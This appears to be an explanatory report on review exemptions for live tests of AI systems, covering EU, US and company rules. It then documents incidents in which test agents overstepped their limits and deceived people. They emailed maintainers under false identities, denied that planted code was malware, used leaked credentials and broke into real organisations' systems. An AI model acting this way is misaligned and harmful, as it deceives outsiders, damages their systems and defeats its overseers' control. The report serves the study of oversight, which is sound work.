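# Review exemptions for live tests of AI systems claimed to pose negligible external risk

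## What is a live test, and what would an exemption let it skip?

Companies, governments and researchers test AI systems both in laboratories and in the real world. A real-world test can affect people who never agreed to take part, so some tests must first pass a review, in which somebody examines the plan and may demand changes or stop the test. An exemption is a rule that lets a class of tests skip a review they would otherwise need. One possible exemption would cover tests whose organisers say the risk to everyone else is negligible.

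In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was running a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times across seven models and left the internet connection on so that the models could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not anticipate that a model would use the connection to act against real people. This happened between 25 and 28 July, although AISI found no resulting harm.

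A live test is a trial in which an AI system can affect people, organisations or systems that are not part of the test, regardless of what was planned. The AISI challenge was a live test. *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act* (Genicot and Moraes, 2025) reports that Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, sorts test environments into isolated laboratories, closed simulations and real-world testbeds. AISI had built a simulation, but because internet access was switched on, it was also running a real-world test.

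The system under test is the AI model together with its tools, permissions, instructions and safeguards as configured for the test. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking, so the system it tested differed from anything on sale, even where the model had the same name. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or email. An outsider is a person or organisation that did not join a test but is affected by it. External impact means the effects of a test on outsiders, including effects that no one has noticed. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

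### Footprint and reach

A test's footprint is its planned size in runs, users, duration and permissions. Its reach is everything the system could affect with the access it has, whether or not the testers intend it to, so a test with a small footprint can have a very large reach.

The AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, is a good example of a live test. *How the AI Village works*, by the project's co-creator Binksmith, describes a fairly modest operation. Just over 15 agents pursue shared goals for four hours each weekday, at a cost of around $10,000 a month. But each agent has its own computer, a Google account with email and an account on GitHub, the platform where programmers share code. In principle, the agents can do anything a person can do on a computer, including emailing almost anyone.

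On Christmas Day 2025 the agents had the goal of doing random acts of kindness. The software developer Simon Willison pieced together the timeline from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025). An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, rather than anybody at Sage, picked Rob Pike, co-creator of the Go programming language, as a recipient. It extracted his email address from the record of a code change on GitHub and sent him a long letter of thanks, which made him furious.

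A list of granted permissions can badly understate what an agent can reach. Willison first thought that Sage should have disabled the agents' email accounts, but then realised that an agent with a browser could register a free account elsewhere. Sage has since told its agents to request approval before they contact real people. According to Binksmith, the message should provide substantial value to the recipient. This rule probably prevents many unwanted emails, but it does less to limit whom the agents can contact, because a refused agent only gets a prompt telling it not to write, and it may not comply. Replies to people who wrote first need no approval.

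### Three kinds of live test

Agent trials, such as the AISI challenge and the AI Village, give a system a task and some access and then watch what it does. The outsiders are whoever the agent encounters. A trial can cause harm even when its tasks are harmless. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) gave agents simple, benign tasks and added ordinary software errors, in a set-up designed to be "as benign as possible". Some of the agents' reactions still had consequential real-world effects, and after one incident the researchers removed the affected website from their list of targets.

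In a second group of tests, researchers expose people to an AI system to see how they respond. It matters a great deal whether those people know they are part of a test. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses comments from an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, in which undisclosed AI accounts argued with users. Some of the accounts posed as professionals or as people with a history of trauma. The experimenters halted the study after moderators, users and the platform's administrators objected. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), by contrast, is a study of urban planning whose organisers recruited participants online, told them repeatedly that they would be interacting with language models, and asked them not to enter personal data. Unlike everyone who met the AI in the planning study, the Reddit users had not joined a study, so on the definition above they were outsiders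 even though they were also the people under study.

Limited deployments offer a product or service to real users on a small scale. Regulators in several industries run "sandboxes", where firms try out new products under supervision. Genicot and Moraes note that the "controlled environment" of a sandbox often amounts to a limited number of real customers, a time limit and some safeguards. Some deployments are closer to social experiments. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a month in which participants at a community event had personal agents to help them find their way around and make choices (the experiment, called Agent Village, is a different project from the AI Village). Users in such a pilot have signed up, but the people their agents deal with may not have, so a deployment to a few hundred customers can affect a much larger group.

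These kinds of test overlap. A bank that gives 200 customers an agent with access to email is running both a limited deployment and an agent trial, and a reviewer who looks only at the customers will miss the agent trial.

### Safety review and ethics review

In an ethics review, a board assesses whether a study treats the people in it acceptably. In the United States, these boards are called institutional review boards, or IRBs. Food and Drug Administration rules, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), let a board approve a study, require changes or disapprove it. Unless a quicker procedure applies, approval requires a meeting attended by a majority of the board, including at least one member with mainly non-scientific concerns, and a vote in favour by most of those present. The Common Rule, the parallel regulation for research that federal departments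 conduct or support, gives boards the same three options, according to the text reproduced in Kutztown University's *Review of Research*.

Safety review is an assessment before a test of whether its risks are acceptable and its safeguards sufficient. Here the reviewer is much less likely to be independent, because AI companies largely assess their own systems, and what reviewers can refuse depends on what the company has promised. For instance, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that OpenAI's policy commits it to "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Platformer asked whether the model involved had critical capabilities and got no answer, though OpenAI told another outlet that it was conducting a thorough review. Companies have begun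 to invite outside evaluators, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the arrangement is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what the evaluators see and which risks they investigate.

A test can pass one of these reviews without undergoing the other. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) presents a tool for adding chatbots to online studies. Its guidance requires researchers who hide the use of a language model to get explicit approval from an ethics committee. For safety, the tool relies entirely on the model provider's built-in mechanisms and does no monitoring or filtering of its own. A committee could therefore approve the deception without anyone having checked how the chatbot behaves when a conversation goes badly. In the planning study, by contrast,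 *Beyond the Townhall* reports that ETH Zurich's ethics commission explicitly reviewed and approved the use of the models.

Agent trials have the opposite gap. A volunteer who maintains open-source software and receives malicious code from an agent is not a research participant, so an ethics board that reviews how a study treats its participants may find none to consider. This is an inference from the remit of ethics boards, not a documented ruling. Studies on social media already strain that remit. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes a "growing mismatch" between such experiments and existing oversight, because platform policies, contracts, privacy law and new AI legislation now apply to them alongside research ethics. *How Far Did They Go?* adds that the usual focus on individual consent can overlook harm to a community, such as a forum whose members can no longer assume that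 they are arguing with humans.

### Four ways to go unreviewed

"It had no review" can describe four quite different situations.

A test may fall outside research-ethics rules, which cover research on human subjects. *Analyst clarifies use of the exempt category* (2004), an article for members of review boards, states, "It's not exempt if it's not human research". Many agent trials probably fall outside the rules for this reason. In *Agent Meltdowns*, the researchers audited their agents' outbound connections only after the experiments, when the paper's peer reviewers prompted them to, and found no unauthorised contact with third parties.

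In borderline cases, the people running a study often decide for themselves whether the rules apply. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of how well agents plan experiments, two unpaid labmates assessed some of the output, and the researchers considered formal ethics review unnecessary. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had 113 participants in its final sample but neither a review nor an exemption decision, because the researchers had no access to a review board. No one outside either team decided whether review was needed, though both studies look harmless. The permissions study obtained informed consent and used a scripted simulation that touched no real accounts.

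A formally exempt study is one that the rules cover but release from full review because it fits a certain category. US regulations don't specify who decides whether a study fits, but the Department of Health and Human Services recommends in its guidance, *Exempt Research Determination FAQs*, that investigators not decide on their own, because of the potential for conflict of interest. At the University of Virginia, an experienced member of the board's staff decides, and investigators must report any change that would end the exemption.

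Expedited review is a lighter review for certain studies that pose no more than minimal risk, a standard that compares a study's risks with those of daily life or routine examinations. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018) lists it in a separate section from exempt research. The full board doesn't meet, but someone still reads the plan. Researchers confuse the two categories. Young (2019), in *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs*, quotes a hospital's review-board supervisor who sees some studies submitted for expedited review that could be exempt, and others submitted for exemption that need expedited review. The names add to the confusion, because some exemptions require a "limited" board review.

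Finally, a test may run under an old general approval. AISI had a standing judgement that open internet access was an acceptable risk in its cyber tests, and concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Research ethics has a partial safeguard against this problem. HHS tells investigators to consult the responsible authority when a planned change might end a study's exemption. For an AI test, the equivalent change could be as small as swapping in a newer model.

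The differences matter for accountability. If an exempt study goes wrong, there should be an official who decided that it qualified and can explain why. A lighter review also involves a reviewer who made a decision. If a test falls outside the rules, only its organisers can account for it, and they may never have written down why they thought it safe. An old approval is arguably the most awkward of the four, because the team can rightly say that it had permission, while the person who gave permission can rightly say that it was for a weaker system.

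An exemption can only free a test from a review it would otherwise have to undergo. If no board or regulator covers an agent trial, an exemption would not remove any review. It might add work for organisers if they had to apply for it and put their reasons on file.

### Two intuitions about low-risk tests

The case for an exemption is that review should be proportionate to risk. If a full board had to convene over two labmates grading a chatbot's output, it would have less time to review something dangerous. Existing law often works this way. The EU's AI Act scales its duties to the risk a system poses and imposes few or none on low-risk systems, as Genicot and Moraes explain. They also recount how the central bank of the Philippines relaxed its rules in 2004 so that two telecoms firms could pilot mobile money. The bank monitored the pilots closely and used what it learned in formal guidelines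 five years later. On this view, small live tests are how people learn what a technology does, and heavy review of trivial tests slows that learning without making anybody safer.

The argument against an exemption is that a review exists to check claims of low risk. Organisers know their own set-up best, but they want the test to go ahead, and they judge its effects from the inside. After the letter to Pike, Binksmith estimated in a reply that Willison reproduces that the time the emails wasted would be "pretty minimal", but admitted that recipients had reacted more negatively than Sage would have predicted. His estimate covered only lost time, and Pike was angry about something else. AISI's staff did not foresee that agents would turn on real people, and the *Agent Meltdowns* researchers had set out to be benign. These cases attracted attention because something went wrong, so they can't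 show how often such forecasts fail, and a reviewer might have missed the same things. But the organisers seem to have been sincere each time, and an exemption that relied on their own assessment would have let all three tests skip review.

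## Which live tests of AI have to be reviewed today?

Very few live tests of AI require permission on the grounds that they might affect outsiders. The European Union comes closest to a general rule, but its approval procedure covers only systems that the law classes as high-risk. US federal agencies have published advice on assessing risk before a test, but companies don't have to follow it. State laws in California and New York regulate the largest developers but do not require them to seek approval for individual tests. Otherwise, review depends on company policy. None of these regimes exempts tests with negligible external impact, mainly because external impact rarely triggers a review.

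### Real-world testing under the AI Act

Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts an AI system on the market or into service. Under the last sentence of that paragraph, the exclusion does not cover live tests, or "testing in real world conditions" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). A developer can therefore test a new system in its own laboratory without having to comply with the AI Act, although other EU laws still apply there.

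The Act also excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, under Article 2(6), and systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The research exclusion doesn't mention real-world testing, so a university that built an agent purely to study it could at least argue that the Act doesn't apply, even if the agent had unrestricted access to the internet.

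The legal term "real-world test" is also narrower than "live test". Under Article 3(57), it means temporarily testing a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system complies with the Act. The provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) specifies the intended purpose in its instructions, marketing and technical documents.

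This definition can miss tests like the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenge. The institute's staff believed they were running a simulation, and they weren't checking a product's compliance with anything. If a laboratory in Paris ran the same challenge with the internet connection on, it could argue that the challenge was excluded as laboratory testing. A regulator might disagree because the agents could plainly act outside the simulation, but the definition depends heavily on what the testers set out to do and much less on what the system can reach.

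### What a high-risk system needs before a live test

Article 60 of the EU AI Act sets the conditions for testing high-risk systems outside a regulatory sandbox. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, border control and law enforcement, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

The provider first writes a testing plan that describes the test's objectives and methods, where it will take place, whom it will involve, how long it will last and how the provider will monitor it. The provider sends the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, which has 30 days to respond. If the authority doesn't respond in that time, the test and the plan count as approved. In countries whose law doesn't allow this tacit approval, the provider has to wait for a decision. Tacit approval keeps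 a slow authority from blocking a test, but a test can then go ahead without anyone outside the company having read the plan.

Approval is only one of the conditions. The main others are:

- The provider registers the test in an EU database, with some exceptions and a non-public section for police and migration systems.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The provider can extend it by another six months if it notifies the authority and explains why.
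- Participants give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Police tests can go without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that the test has no negative effect on the people involved.
- Suitably qualified people oversee the test.
- It is possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions.

During the test, the authority can demand information and carry out unannounced inspections. The provider must report serious incidents, fix the problem immediately or suspend the test, and pay for damage under the ordinary liability rules. Approval doesn't replace any ethics review that EU or national law requires, so a hospital might need both.

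The six-month limit may be too short for some projects. Genicot and Moraes point out that testbeds usually need more than a year, and that one smart-city project, SmartSantander, lasted four years. But the limit prevents a company from running a product indefinitely and calling it a test.

These conditions protect participants much better than outsiders. Article 61 requires that participants be told about the test before they consent, including its aims, its expected duration, any inconvenience, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* reproduces the article and the Act's recitals, which justify these guarantees by the possible consequences of testing for individuals. But the Act defines a test subject as a person who participates. Rob Pike, who received an unwanted letter from an AI Village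 agent, wasn't a participant, so a consent rule of this kind would not have covered him.

The testing plan has a similar weakness. Its required contents cover a test's scope fairly well, but they don't include the tools, accounts or permissions the system will have. A plan could accurately report 50 participants over four weeks and omit that each participant's agent can send email. The European Commission still has to specify the plan's details in a separate legal act, and could require this information there.

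The condition about reversing decisions protects outsiders more, at least on paper. It makes sense for a system that scores loan applications, because a bank can throw out the score and start again. It is much harder to apply to an agent, because actions such as emailing a stranger cannot be undone. If authorities read the condition strictly, many trials of high-risk agents could not go ahead, however small.

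Article 60 has no lower limit on size, so a high-risk test with 20 participants needs the same approval as one with 20,000. The closest thing to an exemption for negligible risk comes earlier, when the provider works out whether its system is high-risk. Under Article 6(3), systems used in the areas listed in Annex III don't count as high-risk if they meet certain conditions and pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider makes this assessment itself. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the provider must document the assessment before putting the system on the market or into service, and national authorities can ask to see it.

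In effect, a company can exempt itself as long as it documents its reasons. This works badly for live tests because the duty to document is tied to the launch, and a live test usually comes before it. A company could decide that its system was low-risk, test it on the public, and write down its reasons only months later. This follows from the wording, but a court or regulator might interpret the duty more broadly.

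### What changed in 2026

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. It extended real-world testing under Article 60, which had covered only the uses listed in Annex III, to high-risk systems in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. Companies testing inside a sandbox can include their testing plan in the sandbox plan, which settles Genicot and Moraes's question about whether companies would need to write both.

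The new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow live tests of high-risk AI in products under Section B of Annex I, such as aircraft, vehicles and, since the Omnibus, machinery. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to these products, because they have their own safety laws. A state that allows the tests must adopt a framework for them and notify the Commission before using it.

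Article 60a is stricter than Article 60 in one way and looser in two. *Article 60a Testing of High-risk AI Systems Covered by Union Harmonisation Legislation* requires the provider and the authority to agree on the testing plan, so the authority's silence should not count as approval. But a national framework does not have to include two of the Article 60 conditions, registration in the EU database and the ability to reverse the system's decisions. The second omission may be realistic, since nobody can reverse a vehicle's decision to brake. But it leaves outsiders to rely on the product's own safety law and the framework's general duty to protect health and safety, even for products that can injure bystanders.

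Oddly, the AI Act's rules for live tests apply earlier than its main duties for high-risk systems. Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The main duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. These duties include the conformity assessment, in which a provider checks that its system meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

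Genicot and Moraes think an important benefit of Article 60 is that it lets companies test without first doing a conformity assessment. But nobody has to do one until December 2027. Until then, a company could apparently sell hiring software in the EU without one, while a competitor that called the same activity a real-world test would need an approved plan. Companies therefore have little reason to use the procedure during these 16 months, and its early record may be weak evidence of how well it works.

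### A live trial of an ordinary agent

Suppose a company in the EU wants to run something like the AI Village, with a dozen general-purpose agents, none of them intended for hiring, policing or any other use on the high-risk list. Does the company need a testing plan?

Live tests of AI systems that are not high-risk almost certainly do not have to be reviewed under the AI Act, although the reason is disputed. Genicot and Moraes call the rules for testing these systems outside a sandbox "unclear", because the Act has no provision on the subject. The Omnibus extended the testing rules only to additional high-risk systems, so it did not resolve the question.

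On one reading, Article 2(8) keeps real-world tests within the AI Act, but a company running one has only the duties that the Act sets for the type of system being tested. The Act has no article on testing ordinary agents, so the company doesn't have to write a test plan or send one to an authority. The Act's bans on certain practices still apply.

The other reading is based on the Act's definition of real-world testing. Under that definition, a test avoids counting as putting a system into service only if it meets the conditions for sandboxes or those of Article 60. A trial of an ordinary agent outside a sandbox can't qualify under Article 60, which covers only high-risk systems. The trial might therefore count as putting the agent into service, since the Act defines that to include supplying a system for the company's own use. The company would then have the same duties as in a normal launch,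 which for a chatbot include telling people that they are talking to an AI.

The second reading is stricter, but neither requires anybody to assess the trial in advance. The company could apply to join a sandbox, and it would still have to follow data protection law and pay for damage under ordinary liability rules. If the agents emailed 10,000 strangers, they might have grounds to complain afterwards.

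This gap matters more for agents than for most software, because an agent's legal category depends on the use its provider intends, while the harm it could cause depends on what it can do. An agent sold for booking travel would be high-risk only if its provider intended it for a listed use, even if it can also contact someone's employer.

### Models that resemble earlier ones

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, the large models on which most agents run. These duties also start late, because the Act's definition of these models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A live test of an unreleased model may therefore not trigger the duties.

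The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, applies earlier in a model's development. It is a voluntary code that helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most capable models, those that may pose "systemic risk". Companies that sign it carry out a full risk assessment before they release such a model, and lighter evaluations during development at trigger points they choose themselves. These can depend, for instance, on how much computing power the training has used, who has access to the model, or what tools it has. A live test could therefore trigger an evaluation if the company had defined its trigger points that way.

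The Code lightens the duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The company needs a reference model whose risks it has assessed and found acceptable, and which it knows well enough to make the comparison. It has to show that the new model creates no materially different risk scenarios and scores at most negligibly higher on relevant capability benchmarks. The new model also can't have any known differences in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk. If the model qualifies, the company doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators.

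The EU's provision for "similarly safe" models is probably the best existing template for a review exemption for AI. The company must compare its model with a specific predecessor and cite evidence, not just assert that the model is harmless. Adding a new tool can mean the model no longer counts as similar, which helps prevent an old approval from covering a changed system. But the comparison covers only systemic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale, so a model could qualify and still send unwanted letters to a large number of programmers. The company also makes the comparison itself, although the EU's AI Office can examine it.

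### Federal advice in the United States

Most agent trials probably fall outside the research-ethics rules. The most detailed US federal guidance for them is a set of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and evaluation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the practices on 16 October 2026. The document uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because, according to ExecutiveGov, an executive order directs agencies to do so.

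The practices introduce the idea of a control incident. The lawyer Frances Green, summarising them in the National Law Review, describes this as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, compromising the operator's policies, controls or security measures for keeping the agents within their task or under human oversight. The AI system is the source of the incident, rather than the target as it would be in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Examples include contacting outside parties without permission and making unauthorised payments. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

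If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them (prompt injection), the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so under this definition those actions don't count as the primary cause of a control incident. This sensibly separates an agent that strays from its task by itself from one that somebody has hijacked, but the distinction makes no difference to an outsider who loses money. An organisation that assessed only the risk of control incidents could miss this danger, which is obvious for any agent that browses the open web.

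The most relevant advice for live tests is that organisations should carry out a structured risk assessment before they start a training run, an evaluation or a deployment. They should start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports. This trigger is much broader than the EU's because it does not depend on the product category or a planned launch, and it covers an evaluation that is supposed to stay inside a simulation. It would have covered the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenge.

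The agencies also recommend giving agents only the access they need and limiting network connections to an approved list of destinations. Operators should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. Unlike the EU's testing plan, this advice directly addresses what an agent can reach.

The assessment has two weaknesses as a safeguard for outsiders. First, it only has to satisfy the leaders of the organisation that wants to run the test. The agencies advise bringing in external auditors to check the controls, but don't give them a veto. Second, one assessment can cover several runs. This is reasonable for a hundred repetitions of the same test, but an assessment can go out of date, as the UK institute's did, unless the organisation decides in advance which changes invalidate it.

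It is also unclear how far the advice applies to small tests. It mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, especially unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. A start-up testing a commercial model on 200 customers may reasonably conclude that the advice is not meant for it, although the agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy highly capable agents of this kind.

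Mitiga sells security services to businesses that such tests could affect, so it has a commercial interest in the question. Its chief operating officer argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the agencies wrote for the laboratories and overlooked the organisations that the laboratories' agents hit. That fairly describes the intended audience, but the agencies do ask operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. The agencies also invite operators to report near-misses to the government, whereas Article 60 in the EU requires reports only of serious incidents, such as death, serious injury or serious damage to property.

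Green, a lawyer, expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If courts agree, an organisation that skipped the risk assessment could struggle to defend that choice after an accident. For now, nothing happens to an organisation that ignores the advice. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a separate part of its general incident guidance for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

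### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use.

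A live test can easily fall below these thresholds. A developer has to publish a report on a new model before or when it deploys the model, but the law doesn't count giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model as deployment. An outside laboratory could therefore run a live test of an unreleased model without triggering the report. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that breaks into one small company's server is far below that level. Where the law does apply, the developer assesses the risk, and the state receives information about it but doesn't approve the test.

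As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows the Californian model. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The shorter deadline helps outsiders learn sooner that something went wrong, but the report still comes after the test.

### Company frameworks

The large AI companies have their own policies on when to assess a model. These policies are the most likely to catch a dangerous test early, because the companies know what they are building, but the triggers for assessment are mostly new capabilities and big releases.

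The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, and to agents that represent a substantial increase in capability, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them. A change in how the company deploys an existing model can also trigger a new assessment if it is significant enough to make the old one inapplicable. A small live test should therefore trigger a review if the agent is much more capable than its predecessors, but probably not if OpenAI has already assessed the model, unless someone decides that the new access is a significant enough change.

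Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also leaves out small tests. Since September 2025, the company has reviewed the safety of large-scale internal deployments, as well as external launches, once a model reaches a critical level of ability in AI research. A ten-person internal trial would be unlikely to qualify as large-scale.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* long tied full assessments to how much a model had improved. The versions in force in 2025 required one after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months' worth of improvements by other means. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around periodic reports on the risks of its models. Neither approach makes an individual live test a trigger for review. A test that starts the week after a periodic report comes out may run for months before the next one.

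A company that runs thousands of evaluations can't convene its leadership for each one. The drawback of these choices is that a familiar model with unusual access gets less scrutiny than a new model with none.

### Regimes, triggers and gaps

| Regime | What triggers a review | Who decides | What a small live test can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 60 | Real-world test of a high-risk system, whatever its size | National authority, or 30 days of silence where national law allows it | Consent from outsiders; a list of the system's permissions |
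| AI Act, Article 60a | Real-world test of high-risk AI in certain products, such as machinery, where a member state allows it | National authority, which agrees the plan with the provider | EU registration; the condition that decisions be reversible |
| AI Act, systems that are not high-risk | Nothing, outside a sandbox | The organisers | Any AI-specific review in advance |
| EU Code of Practice | Release of a model with systemic risk, plus trigger points the company sets | The company, with the AI Office able to examine its reasoning | Attention to small-scale harm; outside evaluators, if the model is similarly safe |
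| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Start or restart of a training run, evaluation or deployment | The organisation's senior leadership | Everything, since the practices are voluntary; a fresh assessment, if an earlier one covers several runs |
| California's SB 53 (New York's RAISE Act is similar) | Deployment of a new frontier model; catastrophic risk from internal use | The developer, under its published framework | The deployment report, if the access is for evaluation; attention to harm short of catastrophe |
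| Company frameworks | Mainly new capabilities, major releases or, at Anthropic, a reporting schedule | The company | A new review, if the model is already assessed and only its access has changed |

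## What have live tests done to people outside them?

Outsiders have lost time, privacy and data because of live tests of AI, and at least one person has faced a public attack on his character. None of the cases below involved physical injury, and much of the harm was modest. But the organisers rarely expected any effect on outsiders, and some affected organisations found out only months later.

### AISI's hacking challenge

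AISI knew that its agents had internet access, but it intended them to attack only the two simulated networks it was comparing, one existing and one new. In 112 of the 122 runs, it found no sign that they did anything else. In the other 10, it counted 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, took 17 of these actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

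Most of the 19 actions came from one Mythos 5 agent pursuing one plan. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows what happened over about a day and a half. The agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It invented people to vouch for the code and emailed both maintainers under false names. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to support its denial.

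AISI's finding of no harm seems fair if harm means a successful attack, but the test still burdened outsiders. The maintainers had to deal with a stranger who was lying to them. A suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. GitHub, which hosted the project, had to help AISI remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. The test was also a near miss for a much larger group, because anyone who used the project could have received malicious code if a maintainer had approved the change.

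GPT-5.6 Sol did less. According to OpenAI (2026), it opened accounts with outside internet services and made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet. The set-up didn't work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server. The model also used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. AISI found that one agent had posted messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and that later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. What one agent did on the internet changed what later agents could do, so the 122 runs were not separate small tests.

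AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, three days after it began, when general monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then, the outsiders had protected themselves. A maintainer had refused the code, and the member of the public had been careful about where to open it. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

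AISI gives several reasons for the agents' behaviour. They kept looking for new routes to a difficult goal, and some of those routes involved deceiving real people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its intended scope. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also exceeded their scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had built a system to monitor the evaluation as it ran, either.

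Finally, AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed this instruction. OpenAI adds that the prompt did list the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. But the agents had no instructions about how to use the open internet.

The only safety review that AISI describes is its old judgement about internet access. Willison was surprised that AISI had put no network restrictions on the agents. He found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given that AISI had also switched off the developers' filters. This is easier to say in hindsight, but AISI knew both facts before the test, so a reviewer who asked what the agents could reach would have had a good chance of spotting the problem.

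### Tests that organisers believed were sealed

Other organisations thought that their agents had no internet access. Irregular, a Tel Aviv security company, builds simulated attacks for the large AI developers, which use them to measure how dangerous a model is before release. Many are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information.

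In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for signs that a model had got online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic had missed this incident at first because its search left out a set of transcripts.

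All four incidents happened in exercises that Irregular had built. Each prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, so the expected impact on outsiders was zero. But the connection was on, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic acknowledges that a range containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk", and an organiser applying for an exemption could have argued this in good faith.

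Models from three other developers also broke into outside systems during tests at Irregular. OpenAI learned on 29 July that one of its models had broken into a real website. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's models compromised an outside organisation, and ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular traced this to the same problem Anthropic had disclosed. In September, after a Wall Street Journal report, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

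Meta's case is the least documented. The others had the following effects, mostly by the developers' own accounts:

| System under test | Who was affected | What happened to them | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | An unrelated party whose machine the agent could reach | The agent gained administrator access, changed settings and read one person's personal information | The run used up its computing budget |
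| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | In the most aggressive run, the agent downloaded users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted an account | The agent lost access when the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The owners of 15 systems that installed a malicious software package, above all one security company | The agent used the security company's leaked credentials to enter its live database | The public software registry removed the package within an hour, and the run later timed out |
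| Internal Anthropic research model | An unrelated organisation near the target on the network | The agent downloaded files and installed a remote-control script | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |
| OpenAI model | The owner of a website with the same name as the fictional target | The agent broke in and used credentials it found to operate the site | OpenAI's statement doesn't say |
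| Google's Gemini | Three companies | The agent guessed a password to enter one system and used leaked credentials to enter the others | Google says the agent stopped itself each time |

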